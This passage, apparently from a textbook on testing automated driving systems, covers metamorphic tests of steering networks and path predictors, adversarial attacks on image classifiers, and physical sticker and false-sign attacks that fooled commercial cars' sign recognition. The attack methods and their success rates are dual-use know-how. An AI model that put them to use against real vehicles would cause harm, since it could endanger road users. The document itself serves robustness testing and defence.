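A test that compares each altered image only with its source can miss a pattern across several altered images. Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give an example with the steering network Autumn in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*. On an empty road, Autumn outputs a steering angle of 0.02, slightly to the left. Adding a red car ahead leaves the angle at 0.02, but a blue car of the same size in the same place changes it to −0.09, to the right. The colour of the car ahead shouldn't determine which way the network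 steers, but both altered images pass at a tolerance of 0.12 because the blue car changes the angle by only 0.11.

Luu and colleagues therefore arrange follow-up images in a sequence that varies one feature, such as the colour or position of the added car, and compare the model's outputs across the sequence. In the Autumn example, this comparison alone would not reveal the problem, because adding the red car left the angle unchanged. The angles with the red and blue cars therefore again differ by 0.11. This difference counts as undesirable only because Luu and colleagues apply a stricter limit to the sequence, equivalent to a difference of 0.08.

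The sequence matters more when the outputs fall on opposite sides of the source output. If the red car had given 0.13 and the blue car −0.09, each would still be within 0.12 of the source output, but they would be 0.22 apart.

Luu and colleagues tested three steering networks on 5,615 Udacity photographs. Switching the added car from red to blue changed the output by more than the strict limit in 26.6% of cases for Chauffeur, 0.5% for Autumn and 0.0% for Rambo. This is a clear weakness in Chauffeur and gives its developers a specific feature to work on. The paper also reports much higher figures, up to 75.9%, for a limit of zero, but these are of little use because any change in the output exceeds that limit.

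The same idea works for classifiers if the tester records the probabilities as well as the classes. Suppose a stop sign gets a probability of 0.95 in full light, 0.93 at 90% brightness, 0.55 at 80% and 0.91 at 70%. The class never changes, so a test that checks only the class passes all three altered images. The dip at 80% still deserves a closer look, because the sign is no harder to read at 80% brightness than at 70%.

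### A test of Baidu Apollo

The experiments above used research networks, but in 2018 two researchers tested the obstacle perception software of Apollo, the driving system developed by the Chinese company Baidu. Luu and colleagues describe the experiment in their review of earlier work. The software processed lidar data, not photographs, but it used a convolutional network to find obstacles, which it then labelled as cars, pedestrians, cyclists or unknown objects.

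A lidar frame in this test usually contained more than 100,000 points, each marking a place where the laser hit something. According to Apollo's specification, a filter first uses a map to remove all points outside the road area. The network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third step draws a box around each obstacle.

The researchers took real frames recorded by Baidu and added a few random points outside the road area, like those caused by dust or sensor noise. Their relation required the software to still find every obstacle on the road that it had found in the original frame. If the filter worked as specified, it would remove the added points and the network would receive the same input both times, so the relation should have held exactly.

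They ran three series with 1,000 pairs of frames each, or 6,000 runs in total.

| Random points added | Pairs | Pairs in which the software found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Ten added points made a pedestrian disappear from the output in one frame, and 1,000 made three cars disappear in another. Obstacles in all four categories disappeared.

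The true violation rates may be higher, because the researchers compared only the number of obstacles. If the software lost a pedestrian but reported a car that wasn't there, the count stayed the same and the test passed. But some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections in the original frame, since nobody checked them against labels. The test also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have compensated for a brief loss.

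Baidu's team confirmed that such losses could happen and suggested training the network on similarly altered data, which might make it less sensitive to stray points. But the experiment tested the filter, the network and the box-drawing step together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the losses. If the filter was letting through points it should have removed, retraining the network would not have fixed that bug.

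## Adversarial tests of visual classifiers

In the Apollo test, the extra lidar points landed at random. An adversarial test instead searches for the worst change within its perturbation bound. The search needs a number to increase, and the usual choice is the loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct class).

If a classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.84, the loss is 0.17. At 0.10, it is 2.30. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the search as finding the change δ that gives

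max L(x + δ, y), for δ in S,

where x is the image, y its label, S the set of permitted changes and L the loss. The classifier fails if the search finds a permitted image that it assigns to any other class. The tester has to check the class as well as the loss, because the correct class can lose probability and still come first.

### From one step to many

The search usually follows the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises when each pixel value increases slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to show why this works so well.

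Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and outputs "stop sign" if the sum is above 0. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the tester may change each value by at most 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. To reduce the sum as much as possible, the tester lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each pixel lowers the sum by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 1,000 lower it by 1.0. An image with a sum of 0.6 ends up at −0.4, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign".

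In general, the score shifts by the number of pixels times the average size of the weights times the bound. The same bound therefore allows a larger shift in a larger image. Random changes shift the score far less because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 1,000 values goes up or down by 0.05, the score typically shifts by only about 0.03.

For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes the image once:

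x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Here ε is the bound, and the sign is +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel value. With a bound of 0.25, one of the tested networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later measured this linearity and found it considerably weaker in the direction of the gradient sign than in random directions. Their attack, which takes a single step in the gradient-sign direction, still works, but a large step can overshoot. For example, darkening a pixel by 8 levels may do hardly any damage even if darkening it by 3 does the most.

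Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

next image = Π(current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss at the current image)).

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 and the bound is 8, it has to stay between 92 and 108. If a step raises it from 107 to 109, Π reduces it to 108. The search often begins at a random point within the bound, and the tester can restart it from other points and keep the worst result.

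Mądry and colleagues tested two networks they had trained on adversarial inputs (adversarial training). The table shows the networks' accuracy under increasingly thorough searches for such inputs.

| Search | MNIST digits, bound 0.3 | CIFAR-10 photographs, bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
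| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Within each column, the network is the same and only the search changes. The accuracy that remains after a search (the robust accuracy) is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy in the true worst case, and a better search could lower it.

### Choosing the bound and the kind of attack

Any classifier fails if the bound on pixel changes is large enough. Mądry and colleagues note that if every pixel value may change by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search can turn any photograph into a uniformly grey image. They mention an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7, a result that mainly reflects its weak one-step search. The choice of distance measure also matters, because a classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

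The tester also has to decide which errors count. An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted search aims for a particular one. For a sign classifier, misreading "stop" as "speed limit 80" is much more dangerous than confusing two types of parking sign, but it may also be harder to cause. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested attacks meant to turn speed limits into the lowest or highest limit and stop signs into speed limits, and the stop sign attacks were the most difficult. An untargeted search is the stricter test of robustness, but a safety team should list the dangerous confusions and search for each separately.

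A team testing its own network has the weights and can compute gradients. A team testing a supplier's sealed component can instead try random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. It can also find adversarial images for a similar public network, called a surrogate, and try them on the component. These transferred images are usually less effective. When Mądry and colleagues used a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate, the original network correctly classified 64.2% of the images produced by a 7-step search, compared with 50.0% when they ran the same search on the original network itself.

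Finally, the change can be digital or physical. A digital test edits the numbers that enter the network. In a physical test, the tester prints a pattern, and the car's camera records it from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so the search must find a pattern that works across these conditions. A common method, expectation over transformation, draws random rotations, sizes and brightness levels and maximises the average loss over them. The tester still has to try the printed pattern, because the printer and camera may lose details that the digital search relied on.

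### How a weak search makes a classifier look robust

Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to most values then makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based search leaves the image unchanged. The classifier appears perfectly robust. But raising a pixel from 103 to 111 changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, so the rounding doubles a change that the search can't detect.

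In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this a shattered gradient. Gradients can also mislead the search if the classifier changes its input at random, or if a long chain of calculations makes the gradients extremely small or large. Each problem has a remedy. For the rounding step, the tester can compute the output with rounding but calculate the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. For random changes, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

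Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, using attacks adapted to each defence and staying within the limits that the defences' developers had set for attacks.

A classifier can also mask its gradients without any added step. If all its scores were 100 times larger, it would still output the same class for every image. But the scores in the first stop sign example would change from 4, 2 and 1 to 400, 200 and 100, and the probability of "stop sign" would be so close to 1 that the computer would round it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient would then be zero, and the search would stop.

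Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoid this with a different loss:

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 4, 2 and 1, the value is −2/3, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The value becomes positive when another class has the highest score.

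AutoAttack, a standard test, runs four searches with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio loss. The third tries to find the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores. A classifier fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

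Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of these. The most striking CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 93.52% on ordinary images. Its accuracy was still 89.48% under projected gradient descent with the usual loss, so a tester who ran only that search would have considered the model excellent. With the new loss, its accuracy fell to 0%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was much more robust, with an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack compared with a reported 47.04%.

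AutoAttack remains a standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, relies on AutoAttack results for 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models. But Croce and Hein regard AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a fixed set of searches can't cover every unusual design.

Testers can also look for signs that a search has failed. Athalye and colleagues list five:

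- One step succeeds more often than many steps.
- A search without gradients beats one with gradients.
- An unlimited bound doesn't bring the accuracy down to 0%.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger bound doesn't produce more failures.

Any of these is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating the list as conclusive. An automated tool, *Auto-ART* (2026), detected 11 of 12 setups already known to mask their gradients. It is a useful first check, but 12 is a small sample and masking in practice may look different.

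The search also has to take every defence into account. In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) built a detector from a metamorphic relation. It rotates each image in half-degree steps and flags it as adversarial if the confidence in the original class drops too far. The detector was right on up to 96.85% of new images. However, they made the adversarial images with the one-step method, which aimed only to fool the classifier. An adaptive search would look for an image that keeps the same wrong class in all its rotated copies. Until somebody tries that, the 96.85% is little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

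### From stickers to commercial cars

The best-known physical tests used stop signs. In 2018, researchers presented RP2, an attack that uses printed stickers to make a sign recognition model miss or misread a sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) reports that RP2 had a success rate of 63.5% in one of the original experiments. Those experiments used academic models, so they didn't show that a production car would drive past the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used altered speed limit signs and reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

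In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't name the cars, but say they come from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits. They recreated RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks meant to hide a sign. Without access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers on two public surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove each car towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking garage.

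They tried 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, three times each. The table gives the number of runs in which the car failed to display the sign.

| Attack | Success on other academic models, as first reported | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
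| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published results failed completely. Success on academic models therefore did not reliably predict success on these cars.

The failed attacks don't prove that the cars are robust, though. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A search that used the cars' own networks would probably succeed more often.

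### What remembering a sign changes

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign every time.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Suppose a sign is in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise it, and the attack works in each period with probability p. Then

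chance of hiding the sign = p^m,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.5 and five periods, an attack has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of making one appear. A report of only the average success per frame would show 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas in which p varies with distance. In their measurements, RP2 hid a stop sign from the model it was designed for in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. From these measurements, the formula gives a success rate of 6.6% against a car with memory. For SIB, the rate falls from 87.1% to 45.1%.

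The formulas assume that success in one period doesn't depend on success in the previous one. Successive views of a sign look alike, so an attack that has worked for two seconds is probably more likely to work in the third. If so, the formulas underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often false signs do.

Memory also can't fully explain the results in the parking garage. All the attacks on car 1, which has no memory, failed, and the two successful attacks were on car 2, which has memory. The low speed may have mattered. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30, so a hiding attack had to work for much longer than it would on a normal road.

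Later results support the idea that false signs are the easier attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create patterns that look like street art or advertising but that sign recognition models classify as signs. They tested the patterns on commercial cars from two leading brands, with ten runs for each scenario. The cars' displays showed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. After every run, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over to the next run.

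Such a test is valid only if people don't see a sign in the images. Of 121 participants, 21% thought that the generated images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, so the car's output was wrong in most people's judgement. Only 41% thought that the images were likely to appear in daily life. In a related experiment, removing the word "STOP" from the design made people much less likely to recognise a stop sign, but the models still recognised it in 82% of images. The models seem to rely too little on the text, which is a specific weakness that developers could work on.

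Other recent attacks have less evidence behind them. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts its pattern around the edge of a sign, where it is less noticeable. Its physical test used academic models and signs printed on A4 paper, so it doesn't show how a production car would respond to a full-sized sign.

A wrong output also doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) studied a simulated car that steers by neural network and passes a billboard with an adversarial pattern. They explain that one wrong output rarely moves the car far, because the system limits sudden steering and corrects itself with the next images. Once a pattern has pushed the car off its original path, the camera also sees the billboard from a position that the search for the pattern didn't cover. DeepManeuver therefore updates the pattern as the simulated car moves.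 On average, it forced the intended manoeuvre 20.7 percentage points more often than earlier methods. Someone testing a complete car should also update the pattern as the car moves, while a test of the classifier alone can end once it outputs the wrong class.

### The label that nobody checks

The implicit oracle in an adversarial test is the assumption that the original label still applies because the change is small, much like the nearest-labelled-input rule. This assumption is usually safe for ordinary classifiers when the change is limited to 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

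Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the assumption that an altered image keeps its original label fails surprisingly often for a very robust classifier. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, about 3 percentage points more than the previous best. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the model. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

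By this rule, 727 of the images, or 28%, were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one altered photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

The three human raters belonged to the research team, and the photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the share may be quite different for a large, sharp road sign. But a distant sign also covers few pixels, and the share probably grows as classifiers improve, as with the nearest-labelled-input rule. Testers should therefore show people a sample of the failures, especially when a new model seems to have reached a limit.

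Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited computing power, robust accuracy on this benchmark would level off near 90%, about the same as their estimate of human accuracy on the same images. To meet a 99% requirement, a classifier would have to output labels that people reject.

### Rare worst cases and ordinary changes

A valid adversarial image doesn't show how often a classifier fails in ordinary driving. In the example with 1,000 pixels, the worst-case change always makes an image with a score of 0.6 fail. But random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.03, so they would almost never cause the failure. For the same reason, Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% means that a failure exists somewhere within the bound for 54.2% of the images, not that their classifier would get more than half of its images wrong in normal use.

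Such failures are still worth looking for. Some people will try to fool cars, and the false signs show that this can work on cars people can buy. Rare failures also become frequent across many cars. Suppose a classifier fails on one frame in 10 million, scattered at random. If 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the classifier will fail about 108 times a day. A test with a million frames would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a directed search might find it in minutes.

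That argument holds only if the search looks for failures that occur on the road. A pattern that shifts each of 120,000 pixel values in the right direction almost never arises by accident. Fog, dusk and faded paint change an image by far more than the usual bound of 8 brightness levels, so passing the adversarial test is almost no evidence that a classifier can handle them. Von Stein and colleagues mention driving systems that failed because of Burger King signs, emergency vehicle lights and the full moon, all without an attacker. Vandals can also cause failures more simply, by covering or stealing a stop sign.

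Protecting a classifier against small pixel changes also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The type of network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reaches 95.2% accuracy with normal training, but their adversarially trained version reached only 87.3% on unaltered images. For a sign classifier, an extra 8 errors per 100 ordinary images would far outweigh the benefit of protection against changes that hardly ever happen. Newer methods have reduced this loss of accuracy, but a team should measure it before adopting the protection.

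For road safety, it seems better to start with natural changes and to test printed patterns and false signs separately, for security. A tester can still search for the worst case among natural changes. For example, the program could vary the brightness, the angle of the sign and the thickness of the fog, with 11 settings for each. That makes 1,331 combinations, few enough to try them all on every photograph without gradients. A failure would involve an image a camera might see, though combinations near the edge of the range need the same readability check as in a metamorphic test. To turn the results into a failure rate, the tester would also need to know how often each combination occurs on the roads where the car will drive.

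## Metamorphic tests of path predictors

Tracks and maps are easier than photographs to alter without unintended changes because they consist mostly of coordinates. Darkening a photograph may hide a sign by accident. A program can move a scene 100 m east by adding 100 m to every east–west coordinate, and the forecast should then move 100 m east too.

### Relations for tracks and maps

| Change | What the forecast should do | When the relation is false |
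|---|---|---|
| Shift the track and map | Shift by the same distance | The tester moves the track but not the map |
| Rotate the track and map | Rotate by the same angle | Rotation blurs a map stored as an image |
| Mirror the track and map | Mirror in the same way | Traffic ends up on the wrong side of the road |
| Enlarge the track and map | Grow by the same factor | Road users now move at unrealistic speeds |
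| Add an obstacle to the map | Send fewer paths through that spot | No path led there before |
| Relabel pavement as road | Send fewer pedestrian paths there | The pedestrian is already crossing |

Even a simple shift of the coordinates can expose a numerical fault. Some maps measure position in metres from a distant origin, and Munich lies more than 5,300,000 m north of it. At that size, a 32-bit floating-point number can change only in steps of half a metre. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 cm between observations, so the stored position stays the same for several observations and then jumps.

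A network can also memorise the place where its training data came from. *UPTor*, which predicts the paths of people near a robot, learned from recordings in which the robot never moved and all positions were in one coordinate system. *UPTor* (2025) reports a test that shifted each sequence by up to 10 m and rotated it by up to half a turn. The predictor gave consistent results if it first normalised each person's position and direction. Without that step, it did well on the original tracks but made larger errors on the altered ones.

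Other developers train on altered scenes instead. *TENET* (2022) describes a transformer trained on scenes that were randomly shifted by up to 3 m, rotated by up to 30 degrees, flipped, and resized by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Such training encourages consistent forecasts but doesn't guarantee them. A tester should find out which changes the developers used and also test with changes beyond them, such as a rotation of 90 degrees.

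Mirroring is the most doubtful of these relations for vehicles. If a tester mirrors an American street, the cars drive on the left and a right turn crosses the oncoming lane. A predictor trained only on American roads may well forecast badly on the mirrored street, but this is a fault only if it is meant for use in countries that drive on the left, such as Britain. Mirroring is much more reasonable for pedestrians on a campus.

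Enlarging a scene also increases the speeds and accelerations in it. With a factor of 2, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves at 2.8 m/s, which is a running speed. A car that took a curve of radius 20 m at 10 m/s now takes a curve of radius 40 m at 20 m/s, and its sideways acceleration doubles from 5 to 10 m/s², about the limit for ordinary tyres. With factors between 0.8 and 1.2, the acceleration stays between 4 and 6 m/s².

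A tester can also remove road users who have no influence on the one being forecast, such as a pedestrian walking away behind the car. The forecast should then stay the same. *CausalAgents* (2022) tests predictors with this kind of change, and points out that a tester who looks for such road users by removing one at a time can wrongly judge some to be irrelevant. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing either one leaves the car blocked, so both seem irrelevant, but removing both lets the car drive on.

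### Why sampled paths need a statistical comparison

Many predictors choose their paths partly at random, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs. For example, a predictor might give a pedestrian a 70% chance of waiting at the kerb and a 30% chance of crossing. If it draws 20 independent paths per run, one run might contain 13 waiting paths and the next 16. A test that required equal counts of waiting paths in both runs would fail about 86% of the time even if the tester changed nothing.

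Using the same random numbers in both runs can work when the test shifts the scene, but it doesn't work when the test mirrors it. Suppose a random number pushes the predicted path 0.5 m to the left in both runs. In the mirrored scene, the path should have moved 0.5 m to the right, so the test finds a difference of 1 m, even though the predictor may treat left and right alike on average.

The alternative is to compare samples of outputs with a statistical test, as *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) describes for programs that search for solutions partly at random. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to path prediction in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*. They credit Guderlei and Mayer (2007) with introducing statistical metamorphic testing and knew of no earlier metamorphic tests of predictors for human movement.

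### The Wasserstein criterion

The test needs a distance between two sets of paths. Spieker and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each path in one set with exactly one path in the other so that the total distance between paired paths is as small as possible.

For example, one run gives three paths that end 0, 4 and 10 m along a pavement, and another gives paths that end at 1, 9 and 4 m. The best matching pairs 0 with 1, 4 with 4 and 10 with 9. The distances are 1, 0 and 1 m, or 0.67 m on average. Comparing the paths in the order in which they came out would have given 4 m, but that order means nothing. (This example uses only the endpoints, while a full test compares whole paths.)

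The procedure for one source input is as follows:

1. Run the predictor several times on the source input. Spieker and colleagues used eight runs with 20 paths each.
2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between every pair of runs, which gives 28 distances for eight runs. Their mean and standard deviation describe the predictor's ordinary variation.
3. Change the input, for example by mirroring it, and run the predictor once on the result.
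4. Mirror the eight source predictions as well, and calculate the distance from each of them to the follow-up prediction.
5. Use a z-test to check whether each of these eight distances is unusually large, and count a violation if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

The z-test expresses a distance in standard deviations from the mean:

z = (follow-up distance − mean source distance) / standard deviation of the source distances.

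Suppose the source runs are 1.0 m apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the follow-up prediction is 1.5 m from one of them. Then z = (1.5 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2.5. If the distances follow a normal distribution, ordinary variation produces a departure at least this large, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.012, and the comparison counts as a violation. A distance of 1.3 m would give a z of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.13, which passes. The upper limit for passing is about 1.39 m.

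The eight comparisons aren't independent, because they share one follow-up prediction. If that prediction is unusual, all eight may count as violations. Running the predictor several times on the changed input as well would reduce this risk.

### The YNet experiment

Spieker and colleagues applied the procedure to YNet, a pedestrian path predictor introduced in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An and colleagues, 2020). YNet draws each past position as a heatmap over a map of the scene and processes the whole stack at once, using convolutional networks rather than recurrent ones. The networks estimate how likely the pedestrian is to end up at each point. YNet then samples 20 goals and predicts a path to each.

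The tracks came from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead video of more than 11,000 pedestrians on the university's campus. YNet forecasts 4.8 seconds of movement from the previous 3.2 seconds at short range, and 30 seconds from the previous 5 seconds at long range.

Spieker and colleagues used two kinds of relation in the experiment. The first mirrored the track and map along the vertical or horizontal axis. They mirrored the segmentation map, which only marks areas such as road and pavement, because mirroring the original photograph would have made words painted on the road unreadable. The second kind of relation changed the factor by which the program shrinks the scene before processing it, from the usual 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3.

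Because the dataset includes the pedestrians' recorded paths, they also checked whether each change affected YNet's average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE). They calculated these errors for the best of the 20 paths and as a mean over all 20, and used a similar z-test to decide whether the follow-up error differed from the source errors. The table gives the percentage of violations under each criterion.

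| Range and change | Wasserstein | Best-of-20 ADE | Best-of-20 FDE | Mean ADE | Mean FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, vertical mirror | 61.0 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| Short, horizontal mirror | 61.9 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| Short, rescaling | 71.1 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Long, vertical mirror | 33.6 | 42.7 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| Long, horizontal mirror | 33.6 | 39.3 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 32.5 |
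| Long, rescaling | 44.1 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 48.0 | 43.3 |

The Wasserstein rates are close to those for the mean errors, although the Wasserstein criterion needs no recorded future. Spieker and colleagues also compared individual verdicts and found substantial agreement. They conclude that the criterion is about as effective as one that needs labels.

### A faulty model or an over-sensitive test?

A violation rate of 61% is not alarming in itself, because a violation does not necessarily mean a dangerous forecast. If mirroring made no difference, about 5% of comparisons would still fail by chance, assuming normally distributed distances. The observed rates are much higher, so YNet probably does treat mirrored scenes differently. Unfamiliarity with such scenes is a poor explanation, because Mangalam and colleagues trained YNet on flipped copies of its scenes and on rotations in steps of 90 degrees,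 which gave it eight times as much data.

But the test doesn't measure whether a difference matters. If the source runs were 0.10 m apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, a follow-up distance of 0.15 m would also give a z of 2.5, even though the extra 5 cm wouldn't change how anyone brakes.

YNet's sampling method makes this problem likely. It draws 10,000 points from its probability map, groups them into 19 clusters, and uses the cluster centres plus an estimate of the most likely position as its 20 goals. Averaging over so many points removes much of the randomness, so repeated runs may be very similar. Even a slight effect of mirroring would then be statistically significant.

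The difference between the two ranges supports the same conclusion. YNet's forecasts probably vary more from run to run at 30 seconds than at 4.8 seconds, partly because Mangalam and colleagues deliberately set it to produce more diverse goals at the longer range. The larger standard deviation would then hide more of the effect. This is more plausible than YNet handling mirrored scenes better when it forecasts further ahead.

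Agreement with the labelled errors doesn't rule out over-sensitivity, because those criteria use the same kind of z-test and can be over-sensitive in the same way. The paper reports how often the errors changed significantly, but not by how many pixels. The choice of 0.05 as the p-value threshold also matters, because raising the threshold improved the agreement between the criteria at short range and worsened it at long range.

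The rescaling violations have further possible causes. YNet measures movement in pixels, so a pedestrian appears to walk 20% slower at a factor of 0.2 and 20% faster at 0.3, and YNet's path-prediction training included no such resizing. YNet also learned to predict positions as blobs of a fixed width in pixels. At a factor of 0.2, a blob of that width covers a stretch of ground 25% wider than usual, so the predicted distribution may spread out even if its centre is right. This sensitivity to scale is a weakness only if the software has to accept images of different sizes.

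So the likeliest answer is both: YNet is somewhat inconsistent, and the test exaggerates how much that matters. A tester could separate the two with a few additions:

- Run the predictor once more on the unchanged input and put the result through the same test. If 15% of these control comparisons fail, the test's false alarm rate is about 15%, not 5%.
- Require a minimum size as well as significance. For example, a violation might need a p-value of 0.05 or less and a distance at least 0.5 m above the source mean.
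- Compare probability maps directly where a predictor computes them. YNet should give the same map for the same input every time, so mirroring that map and comparing it with the one for the mirrored scene avoids the sampling noise altogether.

The minimum size doesn't help with the opposite problem, a predictor so erratic that almost any change passes. If its source runs are 5 m apart on average with a standard deviation of 2 m, a follow-up distance of 8.5 m gives a z of only 1.75. DeepTest had the same weakness when it gave the least accurate steering network the largest tolerance. The tester should also set a maximum follow-up distance, however much the source runs vary.

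### Changes to the map

*Metamorphic Testing of Multimodal Human Trajectory Prediction* (Spieker, Lazaar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to five relations. Three of them mirror, rotate or rescale the track and map together, and the predicted paths should change in the same way. The other two alter only the map, by changing the class of an area or adding an obstacle, and should shift the distribution of predicted paths in a predictable direction.

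Besides the Wasserstein distance, the extension proposes the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same outcomes:

H = √(½ × sum of (√p − √q)²).

Here p and q are each outcome's probabilities in the two forecasts. If a forecast changes from 70% waiting and 30% crossing to 60% and 40%, H is about 0.07. H is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts with no outcome in common.

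The Hellinger and Wasserstein distances can disagree. Suppose a tester divides the ground into squares and all the paths move into neighbouring squares. The Hellinger distance is then 1, the same as if they had moved to the other side of the street. The Wasserstein distance would be small for the move to neighbouring squares and large for the move across the street. It therefore suits a tolerance in metres, while the Hellinger distance suits outcomes such as waiting or crossing, where the physical distance between outcomes matters little.

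Neither distance shows the direction in which the predicted paths changed, and an obstacle relation depends on that direction. If the tester blocks part of the pavement and the predictor puts more paths through the barrier, the distributions differ, but in the wrong way. The tester can check this directly by counting the paths that pass through the blocked area before and after adding the barrier.

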